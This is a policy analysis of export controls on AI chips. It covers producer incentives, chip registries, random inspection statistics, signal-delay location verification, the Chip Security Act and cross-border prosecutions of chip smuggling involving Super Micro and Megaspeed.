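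Extraterritorial rules could also drive allied companies to stop using American parts. The older rules encouraged this because they exempted foreign products with only a small share of American content, such as ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machine in 2019. MATCH would cover equipment with any American content, and even equipment containing a foreign chip made with American tools. A company would have to remove all of its American parts to escape the rules, not just some of them. Since almost every machine also contains a chip made with American tools, an allied toolmaker could hardly escape within a few years.

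Over a decade, the incentive to avoid American jurisdiction may matter more. ASML builds light sources in California, and that jurisdiction would be a reason to build the next such plant in Europe. So far, the clearest substitution has been in China, where local companies' share of chipmaking-tool sales rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, according to the broker Bernstein, as reported by the Hindustan Times. Chinese buyers replace Dutch and Japanese tools as well as American ones, so allied companies can lose this market even if their governments resist Washington.

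### Newer producers

A country with a new chip industry has the most to gain from undercutting an agreement. It has few established customers to lose, and a barred buyer will pay extra and may accept inferior chips. It may also not see the buyer as a threat. In the earlier example, a third state C that had B's capacity but valued the harm at zero would earn 8 by selling while the others refused. Stopping C would therefore take an inducement worth more than 8, compared with just over 2 for B.

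While C is small, the members would need to offer it much less to join an agreement. With a tenth of B's capacity, C could earn only about 0.8, and it would probably still depend on the members for machines, memory or factory capacity. The members could make these supplies conditional on C's adopting the common rule. If they waited until C could manage without them, they would have less leverage and would have to offer more.

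India is the hardest state to bring into an agreement. Rogowsky writes that it resists anything resembling a Western club that would restrict its technological growth, and that American tariffs have pushed it towards China. India signed the San Francisco Declaration, but that does not oblige it to refuse any sale. Offering India chips, machines and a say in future rules would probably be more persuasive than warning it about China's military.

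The United States has also used trade agreements. In agreements signed in October 2025, Malaysia and Cambodia promised to align with all American export controls and to prevent their companies from "backfilling", or replacing sales that American companies had given up. Neither country makes leading AI chips, but the clause could be copied into agreements with countries that might make them later. Malaysia's experience makes the clause less attractive as a model, because its promise to align did not secure access to chips. About a year after signing, Malaysia was among the five countries for which the United States introduced a licence requirement.

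### China as a producer outside the club

China has reason to oppose the controls both as a buyer and as a producer. *US’ policy recklessness to stifle Europe’s interests*, in the state newspaper Global Times, argues that Washington's campaign against China's chip industry harms European companies and that the controls have failed to hold the industry back. Beijing's response suggests that it still takes the controls seriously. Its commerce ministry said it was "strongly dissatisfied" with the November rule and threatened countermeasures, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

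For now, China needs most of the AI chips its companies make. The market research firm TrendForce expects domestic suppliers to take nearly 80% of China's AI server market in 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026). If production outgrows domestic demand, countries that need American licences would be obvious customers. Exports would pay for further development and make those countries' data centres dependent on Chinese software and spare parts. An agreement among the other producers would strengthen China's incentive to export, because buyers they refused could turn only to China.

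Trump and Xi discussed AI in 2026 but settled nothing about chips. In Washington in September, they agreed on a channel for AI-related incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They also extended their trade truce to 10 January 2027. The American trade representative said the United States had taken national-security export controls "off the table" in the trade talks. Trump ruled out slowing American AI development, saying the United States was "leading by at least a year".

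Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new American rule took effect. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that AI chips and export controls remained unresolved. According to the Chinese account, which did not mention chips, the two sides promised an action plan for stable relations and more cooperation on AI. Trump had suggested in an interview that week that China might be allowed to buy Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. The AI Overwatch Act's 18-month minimum would not rule that out.

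China can also use its export controls as leverage. It suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reported that the suspension was due to expire in late November 2026. The two governments have eased controls in return for each other's concessions before. In July 2025 the United States dropped licence requirements for chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing rare-earth magnets. In October 2025 China suspended new controls on rare earths for a year, and the United States suspended a rule extending its restrictions to subsidiaries of listed Chinese companies, according to Euro2day's *Εμπορική εκεχειρία ενός έτους συμφώνησαν Τραμπ-Σι*.

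Mutual limits would be harder to agree on than these deals, because each side would have to restrict itself rather than lift a restriction on the other. An equal cap on AI chips would end the United States' lead, while a cap that preserved the present ratio would commit China to staying behind. The United States might become more interested if its lead shrank, and both governments might accept limits if they came to fear advanced AI more than each other, as Scher and colleagues hope. China would probably also want access to foreign chips or machines in return. Each government would need a way to check the other's chip production and data centres, including military ones.

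A limit on exports to third countries would demand less of the United States and China than a limit on their own stocks. They could agree not to supply large clusters to buyers that lack basic safeguards against theft and resale. The Nuclear Suppliers Group is a precedent, since the United States and the Soviet Union were both founding members during the Cold War. China exports few AI chips today, so it would give up little, but it would have to accept a common standard for other buyers while American controls still treated it as a barred buyer.

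## Tracking chips after they are sold

A shared rule on who may buy AI chips is hard to enforce if nobody knows where the chips are a year after delivery. Methods for tracking chips range from paper records to signals from the chips themselves. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates six that the United States could introduce within about a year. Grunewald also co-wrote the CNAS estimate of smuggling.

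| Method | Maturity | Effectiveness | Intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking export documents | relatively established | low | none |
| Visiting the data centre | established | high | high |
| Fixed cameras | relatively established | medium | moderate, during installation |
| Video tour directed by an inspector | relatively established | medium | moderate |
| Asking for random chips back | new | high | moderate |
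| Measuring signal delay | new | high | none |

Avellar and Grunewald consider a method useful if it makes evasion more expensive, and a method can get a high rating even if it is possible to evade.

### A registry and a chain of custody

Every other method depends on a list of where each chip should be, and no complete list exists. Nvidia sells some chips directly and others through server makers and a few large distributors, which supply many small resellers around the world. BIS knows what exporters have shipped in total, but not what a data centre holds today. Its general rules do not require companies to keep inventory logs, but foreign data centres with special approval must keep them and report twice a year. Under American law, a chipmaker is not liable for what a later reseller does unless the chipmaker knew of the plan, and it may not deliberately ignore warning signs.

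The record of who holds a chip usually ends with the manufacturer's own customer. In one recent case, the server maker Gigabyte confirmed that Blackwell servers found in a Shanghai data centre had originally gone to an unnamed customer in Malaysia, according to Lowyat.NET's *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*. A chain of custody would also have to show who had the servers next.

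Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would begin with such a registry. To follow a chip for its whole life, the registry would need roughly these reports:

| Event | Who reports | What an inspector can check |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | designer and packaging company | whether they registered every finished chip |
| Assembly | server maker | which chips are in which server |
| Sale or resale | seller and buyer, separately | whether the two reports agree |
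| Move to another site | owner | whether the new site is allowed |
| Repair | owner and repairer | what happened to the chip they removed |
| Scrapping | owner and recycler | proof that the recycler destroyed the chip |

If the buyer and seller each reported every sale, a lie by one of them would be exposed, but not a lie they had agreed on. Scrapping also needs a second report, because inspectors can't select a chip that is no longer on the register. Inspectors could also compare the number of chips reported as scrapped with normal failure rates. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, a data centre with 10,000 chips would replace about 45 a year, and one that reported 500 scrapped chips would warrant an inspection.

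Keeping a registry costs little compared with sending inspectors abroad, but whoever holds it can see every company's purchases. The registry also depends on honest entries. Companies can forge documents and hide their owners, so Avellar and Grunewald expect document checks to work only against evaders of low or moderate skill. They also doubt that every foreign government would help record re-exports.

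A new registry would also miss the chips that smugglers have already diverted, though those would matter less each year as newer chips replaced them.

### Random inspection

Inspectors can test a registry without looking at every chip. If a share *m* of the registered chips is missing and the inspectors check *n* chips at random, the probability that they find at least one gap is

1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

If 2% of a large stock of chips is missing, inspectors have a 98% chance of finding any given chip they check in its place. The chance that they find all 150 chips they check is 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 5%, so they have about a 95% chance of discovering at least one missing chip.

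| Share missing | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding a gap |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The size of the stock hardly affects these numbers as long as the stock is much larger than the sample. Inspecting a large stock therefore takes little more work than inspecting a small one, but more chips can go missing undetected, since 2% of 5,000 chips is 100 and 2% of 500,000 is 10,000.

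How a smuggler spreads the losses matters more. If 2,000 chips are missing from one data centre with 10,000, a fifth of its stock is gone and 14 checks are enough. If the same 2,000 are missing evenly from twenty such data centres, each has lost only 1%, and 14 checks at one of them have just a 13% chance of finding a gap. Inspectors would need about 300 checks drawn from all twenty sites, so they need a register that covers every site.

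Honest owners can also have gaps, because they replace chips that fail. With a failure rate of 0.45% and a register that owners update only once a year, 150 checks at the end of the year would find at least one replaced chip about half the time. If owners reported replacements every month, that would fall to about 5%. Owners should therefore be questioned about a single gap before they are penalized for it.

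The calculation assumes that inspectors choose the chips, can see each one they choose, and can recognise a fake. If the host chooses the sample, it will pick 150 chips that are there, and inspectors will have no chance of finding a missing one. The host can also hide missing chips by closing the room where they should be, unless inspectors count every chip they cannot see as missing. Fakes are harder to deal with. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants showed inspectors dummy servers with copied serial numbers. If the host has replaced every missing chip with a dummy and inspectors recognise only one dummy in ten, the probability that 150 checks will reveal a missing chip falls from 95% to 26%.

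Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors examine labels for tampering and check that the machines work. Inspectors would use serial numbers as a first screen. For a stronger test, they would switch on a chip and verify its identity using a cryptographic key stored inside it, which a dummy does not have. This takes more time per chip, so it suits a small sample.

Visits are expensive and intrusive, and Avellar and Grunewald would reserve them for risky exports and for cases where another method has found something odd. Video costs less. Fixed cameras can monitor the servers, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's cameras monitor nuclear material, or an employee can carry a camera through the building while an inspector gives unexpected instructions, such as to hold up a code. The main danger is a fake feed generated by AI. Unpredictable requests and cameras that digitally sign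 their recordings make faking harder, but inspectors still learn less than they would in person.

Inspectors could also ask owners to send chips to them. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS pick serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to deliver those chips to a nearby American embassy, consulate or trade office. A chip that arrives in time was very probably in the country when BIS asked for it. The sampling arithmetic is the same as for a visit, but no foreign official has to enter the data centre. BIS could lend the owner a replacement while it examines the chip. The embassies would need secure storage and staff who can identify fake chips, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

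All these checks cover only declared chips. Before 1991 the International Atomic Energy Agency mainly inspected declared facilities in Iraq and missed a secret weapons programme. Afterwards it began to use all the information it had about a country. A chip agreement would likewise need customs data, price reports and tips from informants alongside its inspections.

### Location verification by signal delay

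A chip that is running and connected to a network can help prove where it is. A server called a landmark, whose location is known, sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back. The signature shows which chip replied, and because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the reply in advance. The landmark measures how long the reply took.

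Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second. If the reply arrives within one millisecond, the signal has covered at most 200 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 100 kilometres:

200,000 km/s × 0.001 s ÷ 2 = 100 km

The chip is usually much closer to the landmark than the maximum distance calculated from the reply time, because cables rarely run straight and the chip needs time to sign its reply. A slow reply may come from a nearby chip on a busy network, so the method can show that a chip is near a landmark but not that it is far away.

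With several landmarks, each reply time gives a circle, and the chip must be where the circles overlap. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also describes statistical methods that compare the reply times with past measurements to find the chip's most likely location. It warns that these network checks are not sufficient on their own.

The location is accurate to about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to a Center for Security and Emerging Technology assessment cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to distinguish Singapore from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, since a signal over fibre would need at least 26 milliseconds for the round trip. Verification is harder near a border. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometres from China, so a landmark in Singapore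 would be of little use there, and the scheme would need one in northern Vietnam.

Location checks based on reply times would not show who is using the chip, however accurate they became. If the owner moves a server from one company's data centre to another's in the same Malaysian town, or rents it to a barred customer over the network, the reply times may not change.

The method also cannot track chips while they are in a crate or a warehouse. A chip that later does not respond may be broken, switched off, deliberately disconnected or in China. The registry would need to set a deadline for each new chip's first report, so that a long period without contact prompts an inspection.

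Avellar and Grunewald report that researchers have built a rudimentary working version for the H100. They cite estimates that the software would cost less than $1 million and the landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. At December 2026 prices in the United States, $12.5 million would buy only about ten to sixteen servers with eight B300s each.

Security is the harder part. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider the main problem to be protecting the chip's secret key, because anyone who extracted it could make another device answer in the chip's name. The landmarks need protection too, since someone who controlled one could falsify its measurements. An evader might also manipulate the network between the chip and the landmark. Densely placed landmarks and a register of each chip's expected location make these attacks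 harder, and better physical protection for the key would make the answers more trustworthy.

### Nvidia's software and Chinese suspicions

Nvidia confirmed in December 2025 that it had built technology that could indicate which country a chip is operating in. Customers could choose whether to install it. According to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*, the technology uses the chips' built-in security functions rather than GPS. Reuters reported that Nvidia nevertheless opposed a bill that would require location checks and reports of diversion. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026.

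Nvidia seems to have been less doubtful in private. Congressman Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that the company's representatives responded to the technical requirements with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays the interview, adds that the representatives never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to questions about it. Foster has an interest in the bill, but Nvidia's product supports his account.

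On 30 November 2026, days before its chief executive appeared before a Senate committee, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) based outside the United States to use the software, now called Fleet Intelligence. It also promised to keep checking customers' sites after delivery. The software covers more than 100,000 chips so far. Even if all were B200s, they would amount to about 250,000 H100-equivalents, less than a tenth of what Nvidia shipped in the last quarter of 2025.

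The requirement would have covered a company like Megaspeed, but it does not cover resellers or firms that say they are buying chips for their own use. Nvidia has not said when the requirement will begin or exactly how the tool will verify locations during an audit, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). A program on the customer's servers reads data about the chips and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The tool also works on chips of the H100's generation, but only Blackwell and later chips can prove their identity cryptographically, so Nvidia has to rely on weaker evidence for the older ones.

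China's government objected to such features even before Nvidia offered them. In July 2025 it accused the company of building "tracking and positioning" and "remote shutdown" technology into its chips. Nvidia replied that its chips contained "no backdoors, no kill switches, no spyware", according to heise's *Nvidia working on tracking function for AI chips against smuggling*. Although location software that a customer knowingly installs is different from a hidden backdoor, a Chinese buyer cannot easily rule out that a chip with one remote function has others, and that doubt helps Huawei's sales.

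### The Chip Security Act

Legislators introduced the Chip Security Act, the bill that Nvidia opposed, in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) records the committee's approval on 26 March, and Avellar and Grunewald note that the vote was unanimous. By November the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the Act, which the Trump administration had not endorsed, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Congress has not yet passed the final defence bill, which is due to include the Act with minimal changes, according to Eastland.

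The version that Congressman Bill Huizenga offered in June, in another *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, sets these deadlines, counted from the day the act becomes law:

| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| 210 days | the Commerce Department recommends tracking methods to Congress |
| 270 days | it proposes rules |
| 1 year | exported AI chips must have a method that can reliably show diversion |
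| 2 years | it reports on stronger methods, then again each year for three years |
| up to 2 years after an assessment | it may require the stronger methods |

The act would not necessarily require location signals. The department could instead accept regular inspections, or statements by a reliable company that it still has all its chips, and could set different requirements for different regions and companies. It could not use the act to demand location checks that require new hardware, a kill switch, or a feature that stops chips from working outside a permitted area. The requirements would not apply to chips in the United States. The department could waive them if they burdened American companies too much and foreign rivals sold enough untracked chips.

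Under Huizenga's amendment, the Commerce Department may also recommend looser export rules for countries that receive chips with tracking. Brazil or Malaysia might accept tracking more readily if it replaced a licence requirement.

The bill became milder on its way through Congress. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a self-described layperson, finds that the main deadline grew from 180 days in the first version to a year in the committee's. She also objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections without saying that they must be random or unannounced. The sampling arithmetic supports her objection, because a host who knows the date has time to borrow chips or prepare dummies. The department could fix this in its rules. The committee's text also required companies to report chips whose location they could not confirm, but the June amendment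 says only that the rules "may" include such a duty.

Both texts let the Commerce Department keep a record of each exported chip's location and user but do not require it to. Rehman would make the record compulsory because a later treaty could use it. The record would also be the simplest way to find out which chips have stopped reporting.

### The Emirati proposal

The United Arab Emirates proposed a more demanding system at the Pax Silica summit in June 2026. Its "assurance platform" would continuously show where advanced American chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised, according to MENA Startup Digest's *UAE, Qatar, and Bahrain Sign Key US-Led Pact*. The platform builds on a system that the Emirati company G42 already has for regulated technology, and the Emirates presented it as a model for other members.

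Continuous records would show who controls the chips and how they are used, which signal delay does not. An inspector would not have to wait months to learn that a Malaysian data centre had a new owner or main customer. But the records would reveal far more about the customers' business than a location does. MENA Startup Digest says the platform uses "cryptographic token-level tracking", which could mean digital credentials attached to each chip or records of the tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process. Records of the text would be much more sensitive.

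G42 is also one of the buyers the platform would monitor. Its exemption from American licences is temporary, so it has a strong interest in showing that its chips are safe. For the same reason, other governments would want someone else to run the platform, or at least to check its records against inspections G42 cannot predict.

### How ready the technology is

Avellar and Grunewald's ratings concern export controls, where the likely evader is a trading company. A treaty would have to withstand a state that owns the data centre, controls the local network and can spend years attacking a chip in a laboratory. Scher and Thiergart examined that case and concluded that physical inspections could start immediately if governments allowed them, while location checks on the chip would probably need better protection against tampering. Most of the other verification methods they studied need years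 of research. They recommend following chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, which may be hard to detect.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 mechanisms on a four-step scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative" and finds that those a treaty needs most are the least mature. Cloud companies' billing records, which show who uses how many chips, are available now. A meter on the chip that counts its calculations still "requires R&D". Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop such hardware and another four years to deploy it widely enough, so a project that began today would finish between 2032 and 2034. By then more countries may make advanced chips, which would make it harder to get every producer to include the meter.

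Ansari also argues that chips need not be tamper-proof, only tamper-evident, meaning that an attack leaves traces. Nuclear inspectors rely on the same principle when they seal a container that anyone could break open. Someone must later check the chip for those traces, so even advanced hardware would still require visits.

Checking a chip's location requires much less of the chip than metering its use, and existing chips can already perform a basic location check. An agreement against resale by traders could therefore start with a registry, random checks and location checks based on signal delay. But a treaty that limited the training of AI models in the United States and China would have to rely heavily on inspectors at first.

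### Who should hold the data

In Nvidia's system, the manufacturer holds the data and the American government can request it during an audit. This is quick to set up, but Nvidia profits from the sales it would be checking, and the host state has no access of its own. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, has urged the company to disclose which firms buy its chips so that his government can help prevent unauthorised re-exports. If BIS ran the registry instead, it could investigate what it found, but other producing states would have to give Washington their companies' customer lists.

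An international body would be more acceptable to most members, but a complete list of the world's AI chips would attract spies. Members could reduce this risk by having each state keep the detailed records for its own territory and send the body only serial numbers, dates and encrypted entries. The body would pick the samples, and the state would have to open the matching entries for inspectors. The problem is partly recognized in Huizenga's amendment, which directs the Commerce Department to explain how tracking would work in countries whose laws restrict sending data abroad.

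A state that fears a rival's company needs protection against false results and spying. Open-source software helps against spying. Fleet Intelligence's program is open source, so a buyer can check what data it collects. The buyer still can't see what Nvidia's cloud service does with that data or what other functions the chip has. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a device that would measure its distance from a landmark without identifying itself. It would then report only that it was in a permitted area, without giving even a rough location.

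False results are harder to produce if no single party controls the measurement. Two rival states could each run some of the landmarks and accept a location only if both sets agreed. They could also jointly select which chips to inspect. With 10,000 numbered chips, each side would seal a number from 1 to 10,000 in an envelope. Inspectors would add the two numbers and subtract 10,000 if the total was higher than that, so 7,312 and 5,940 would select chip 3,252. Neither side could steer the choice as long as it had to seal its number before seeing the other's.

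These arrangements still require both sides to trust the chip itself. An American company designed it, and a Chinese inspector cannot fully examine its inner workings. The United States, for its part, could not be sure that a Chinese laboratory had not extracted a chip's key. Scher and Thiergart propose relying on physical access instead of technology in the chip. Inspectors from both sides can count chips and watch the doors with cameras that they have examined together, without trusting any data from the chips. Each government would then have to admit the other's inspectors to some of its most sensitive buildings.

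## Investigating and punishing diversion across borders

A location check or an inspection can show that a chip is missing. Before a court can punish anyone, investigators also have to establish who moved the chip, where it went and which law they broke. The evidence is usually spread across several countries. The seller may be in California, the warehouse in Taiwan, the company that placed the order in Thailand and the buyer in China.

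### The American prosecutions

The largest case became public on 19 March 2026, when prosecutors in New York unsealed charges against Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a press release by the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, alleges that they had a company in Southeast Asia order servers as if for its own use. Many of the servers went from the United States to Taiwan and on to that company, which allegedly had them repacked in unmarked boxes and sent to China. Because Liaw and Chang worked for Super Micro, the alleged scheme had to deceive Super Micro's compliance staff as well as the government.

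Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. He admitted four counts, including obstruction of justice, according to UDN. Prosecutors say that in December 2025 he lied to Commerce Department inspectors who had come to check servers already in China. His sentencing is set for 8 September 2027. Liaw denies the charges, and Sun's plea does not prove Liaw's guilt. A court had scheduled Liaw's trial for 2 November, and his not-guilty plea still stood late that month, according to Hindustan Times' *The Other Nvidia Romance With an Executive at a Company*. Chang is a fugitive. Super Micro is not a defendant and calls itself a victim of the scheme.

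In an earlier case, Operation Gatekeeper, American agents recovered some of the goods. Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. They had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. The Justice Department announced the case that December, along with charges against two other men and the seizure of more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash. Agents can seize goods that have not yet left the country, but in the Super Micro case the real machines were allegedly long gone and dummy servers had taken their place.

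| Case | Value of goods | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | $2.5 billion bought, at least $510 million allegedly diverted | one guilty plea, one denial, one fugitive |
| Operation Gatekeeper | at least $160 million | guilty pleas by Hsu and his company, charges against two others |
| Thai route | millions of dollars | charges against three people, March 2026 |
| Computer dealer in California | more than $300 million | arrest, announced October 2026 |
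| Singapore fraud case | more than $390 million | charges against three men, February 2025 |
| Megaspeed | billions of dollars bought, diversion unproven | investigations in several countries, blacklisting in November 2026 |

The Thailand case comes from MCAC's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* (2026). The defendants allegedly tried to buy chips from a California hardware company, so the table counts attempted purchases.

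Court cases move slowly compared with how quickly chips are replaced. Prosecutors date the start of the Super Micro scheme to October 2023, almost four years before Sun's sentencing, and Nvidia has since replaced the H100 with two newer generations of Blackwell chips. A case against a large company can take even longer. American prosecutors charged Huawei in early 2019 with offences unrelated to AI chips, and a jury did not convict it until November 2026, on 10 of 12 counts, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese tech giant Huawei is guilty of conspiracy to steal trade secrets* (2026). Huawei plans to appeal. A conviction that late may deter other smugglers, but it does not take back the computing power already delivered.

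### Two governments investigating Megaspeed

A government can blacklist a company much faster than it can convict one, because blacklisting does not require proof of a crime. BIS still took about two years to blacklist Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company. Singapore was investigating the company at the same time, and for months neither government seems to have known much about the other's work.

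| Date | United States | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | the Commerce Department opens an inquiry | |
| February 2025 | | police and customs open their own investigation |
| May 2025 | the department asks Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed | |
| June 2025 | BIS inspects Megaspeed in Singapore | the government first learns of the American interest |
| July 2025 | | police and prosecutors ask the United States for help |
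| February 2026 | | they find too little evidence to charge a former executive |
| November 2026 | BIS blacklists Megaspeed | the investigation of the company continues |

Most of the Singaporean dates come from a government statement that La Prensa summarised in *Singapur acusa a EEUU de obstaculizar investigación sobre presunta espía china*. The suspicious exports had gone through Malaysia, so Singapore needed records from abroad. Its police first approached Super Micro, which had supplied servers. The government says the company's cooperation was limited, though Super Micro told Mint, in *What to know about Super Micro Computer*, that it had been responsive. From September 2025 Singapore also asked the Justice Department and the FBI for help several times and, by its own account, received little.

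In February 2026 Singapore's police and prosecutors concluded that they could not charge Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former managing director. They gave her a stern warning and barred her from returning. When The Straits Times asked the US Justice Department about its response for *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case*, the department did not explain it and only pointed to its press release on the Super Micro charges. Those charges may partly explain the response, because US prosecutors unsealed them a month after Singapore's decision and rarely share evidence while preparing an indictment.

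BIS's delay is harder to explain. It did not blacklist Megaspeed until 23 November 2026, 17 months after Nvidia put the company on its internal no-sell list in June 2025. By then, reports of an affair between Alice Huang and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had drawn attention to the case. Jensen Huang had resigned over the reported affair on 12 November and returned on the day of the listing. Democratic legislators are investigating whether Nvidia influenced the Commerce Department's handling of Megaspeed, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

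Other companies besides Megaspeed also benefited from delay. BIS had added nobody to its Entity List since October 2025, when the United States and China agreed on a trade truce. Reuters had reported in June that the United States was holding off listing the AI company DeepSeek and the memory maker CXMT. The timing suggests that diplomacy contributed to the delay, and more investigators would not have changed that. Senator Pete Ricketts had proposed a bill that would force a decision within 30 days, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*.

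The listing covers seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. One is a Singapore unit of Alibaba, according to Eastland and Diaz in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*. Alibaba denies ever diverting restricted chips, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. BIS based the decision on a "significant risk" of diversion, a much lower standard than proof in court.

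Chris McGuire, the former White House official, argued that the listing would hardly affect Megaspeed because BIS had left out a footnote that extends such bans to foreign-made goods, which include most Nvidia chips. BIS replied that any export of advanced AI chips to Megaspeed is now unlawful, wherever the chips are made. Tom's Hardware largely sides with BIS in *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, because a separate foreign direct product rule already covers advanced chips worldwide. The omission could still matter for weaker chips made abroad. For advanced chips, the main change is that BIS now presumes it will deny export license applications for Megaspeed, whereas it would review another Singaporean buyer's application case by case.

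### Why Singapore punishes lies but not violations of American law

Singapore's best-known prosecution is for fraud and does not mention American export controls. An anonymous tip-off led to raids on 22 locations in February 2025, according to CNA's *Probe on Nvidia exports*, and prosecutors charged three men the next day. Two of them ran a technology company called Aperia Cloud Services and allegedly told a supplier that its servers would go only to authorised end users. The third allegedly named a false end user. The servers went to Malaysia, and the home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, said the government did not know whether they had stayed there.

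The men are accused of deceiving the supplier, which Singapore would treat as fraud even if the United States had no export controls. Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry explained in its *Oral reply to PQs on Singapore’s approach to export controls* (2025) that the country's Strategic Goods (Control) Act follows lists that many states have agreed on, such as those of the United Nations Security Council. The American chip rules are unilateral, so Singapore has no legal duty to enforce them, although it expects companies to take them into account.

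A small trading state has good reasons to keep to this position. Singapore's parliament has no say in American rules, which changed repeatedly between 2025 and 2026. The ministry also stresses that Singapore treats all its trading partners alike. If its customs officers enforced American controls on chips, China could ask them to enforce Chinese controls on rare earths. A false declaration, by contrast, damages confidence in Singapore's own paperwork, and its business as a hub depends on that confidence.

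However, fraud law is an awkward substitute for export controls. Prosecutors have to show that someone lied and that the supplier was deceived, which is harder if the supplier's staff knew the truth, as prosecutors allege in the Super Micro case. A buyer who makes no false statement may be able to resell the servers without committing an offence in Singapore. The evidence is also likely to be abroad, with the supplier's records in the United States and records of the servers' later movements in Malaysia.

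### What hub states do

After the November rule, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong offered to facilitate American checks on companies in Singapore. He said his government knew exactly how data centres there used their chips, according to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia, Both Pledge Compliance*. That knowledge covers only the small share of chips that physically enter the country. For the rest, Singapore has no servers to inspect, but it can provide invoices, bank records and information on who owns the companies. The Straits Times reported that, a week later, Wong said the two governments were working out a mechanism "where America can do its own enforcement", which would mean Singapore helps the United States apply American law but does not apply it itself.

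Malaysia has gone further by requiring a permit, since July 2025, to export or tranship high-performance American AI chips, so its customs officers can stop an undeclared shipment under Malaysian law. It is also investigating Megaspeed's local unit and checking whether chips that entered the country have left again. But the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said in November that he had not yet received evidence that data-centre tenants had illegally re-exported chips, and that he wanted to see shipping documents before acting. The American agencies may need Malaysian customs records to produce such evidence, so each government can end up waiting for the other.

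Local police can quickly check whether chips are where they are supposed to be. Ang (2026) reports in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* that officials, at the FBI's request, raided Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary and found unused server racks without the expected chips. The empty racks suggest that nobody had installed the chips there, but they do not show where the chips went. Indonesia responded to the November rule by studying its effect on investment. A Thai vice minister said her government was prepared for the rule and would examine data centres more closely.

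Taiwan's enforcement matters because so many servers pass through the island. Taiwanese investigators searched the homes of six people and, according to Tom's Hardware, some of Super Micro's offices. Super Micro disputes that its offices were searched and says it gave the police access voluntarily. Taiwanese prosecutors later indicted nine people over the alleged smuggling of B300s. Taiwan could use these indictments to try people whom American courts cannot easily bring to trial.

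### Staff, money and penalties at BIS

A member of Congress said in February 2026 that BIS had 11 export control officers stationed abroad. They have to check all kinds of controlled goods, not just chips. Malaysia alone has 117 approved data-centre projects. An officer visiting two a week would need more than a year to see each one once, leaving no time for visits in Singapore or Thailand.

Published figures for the bureau's budget differ mainly because some are requests and others are approved sums. Congress provided about $191 million for the 2025 financial year. The administration requested about $303 million for 2026, which would have been a 59% increase, and Congress approved about $235 million, an increase of 23%. The approved 2026 budget is less than a tenth of the value of the servers in the Super Micro case.

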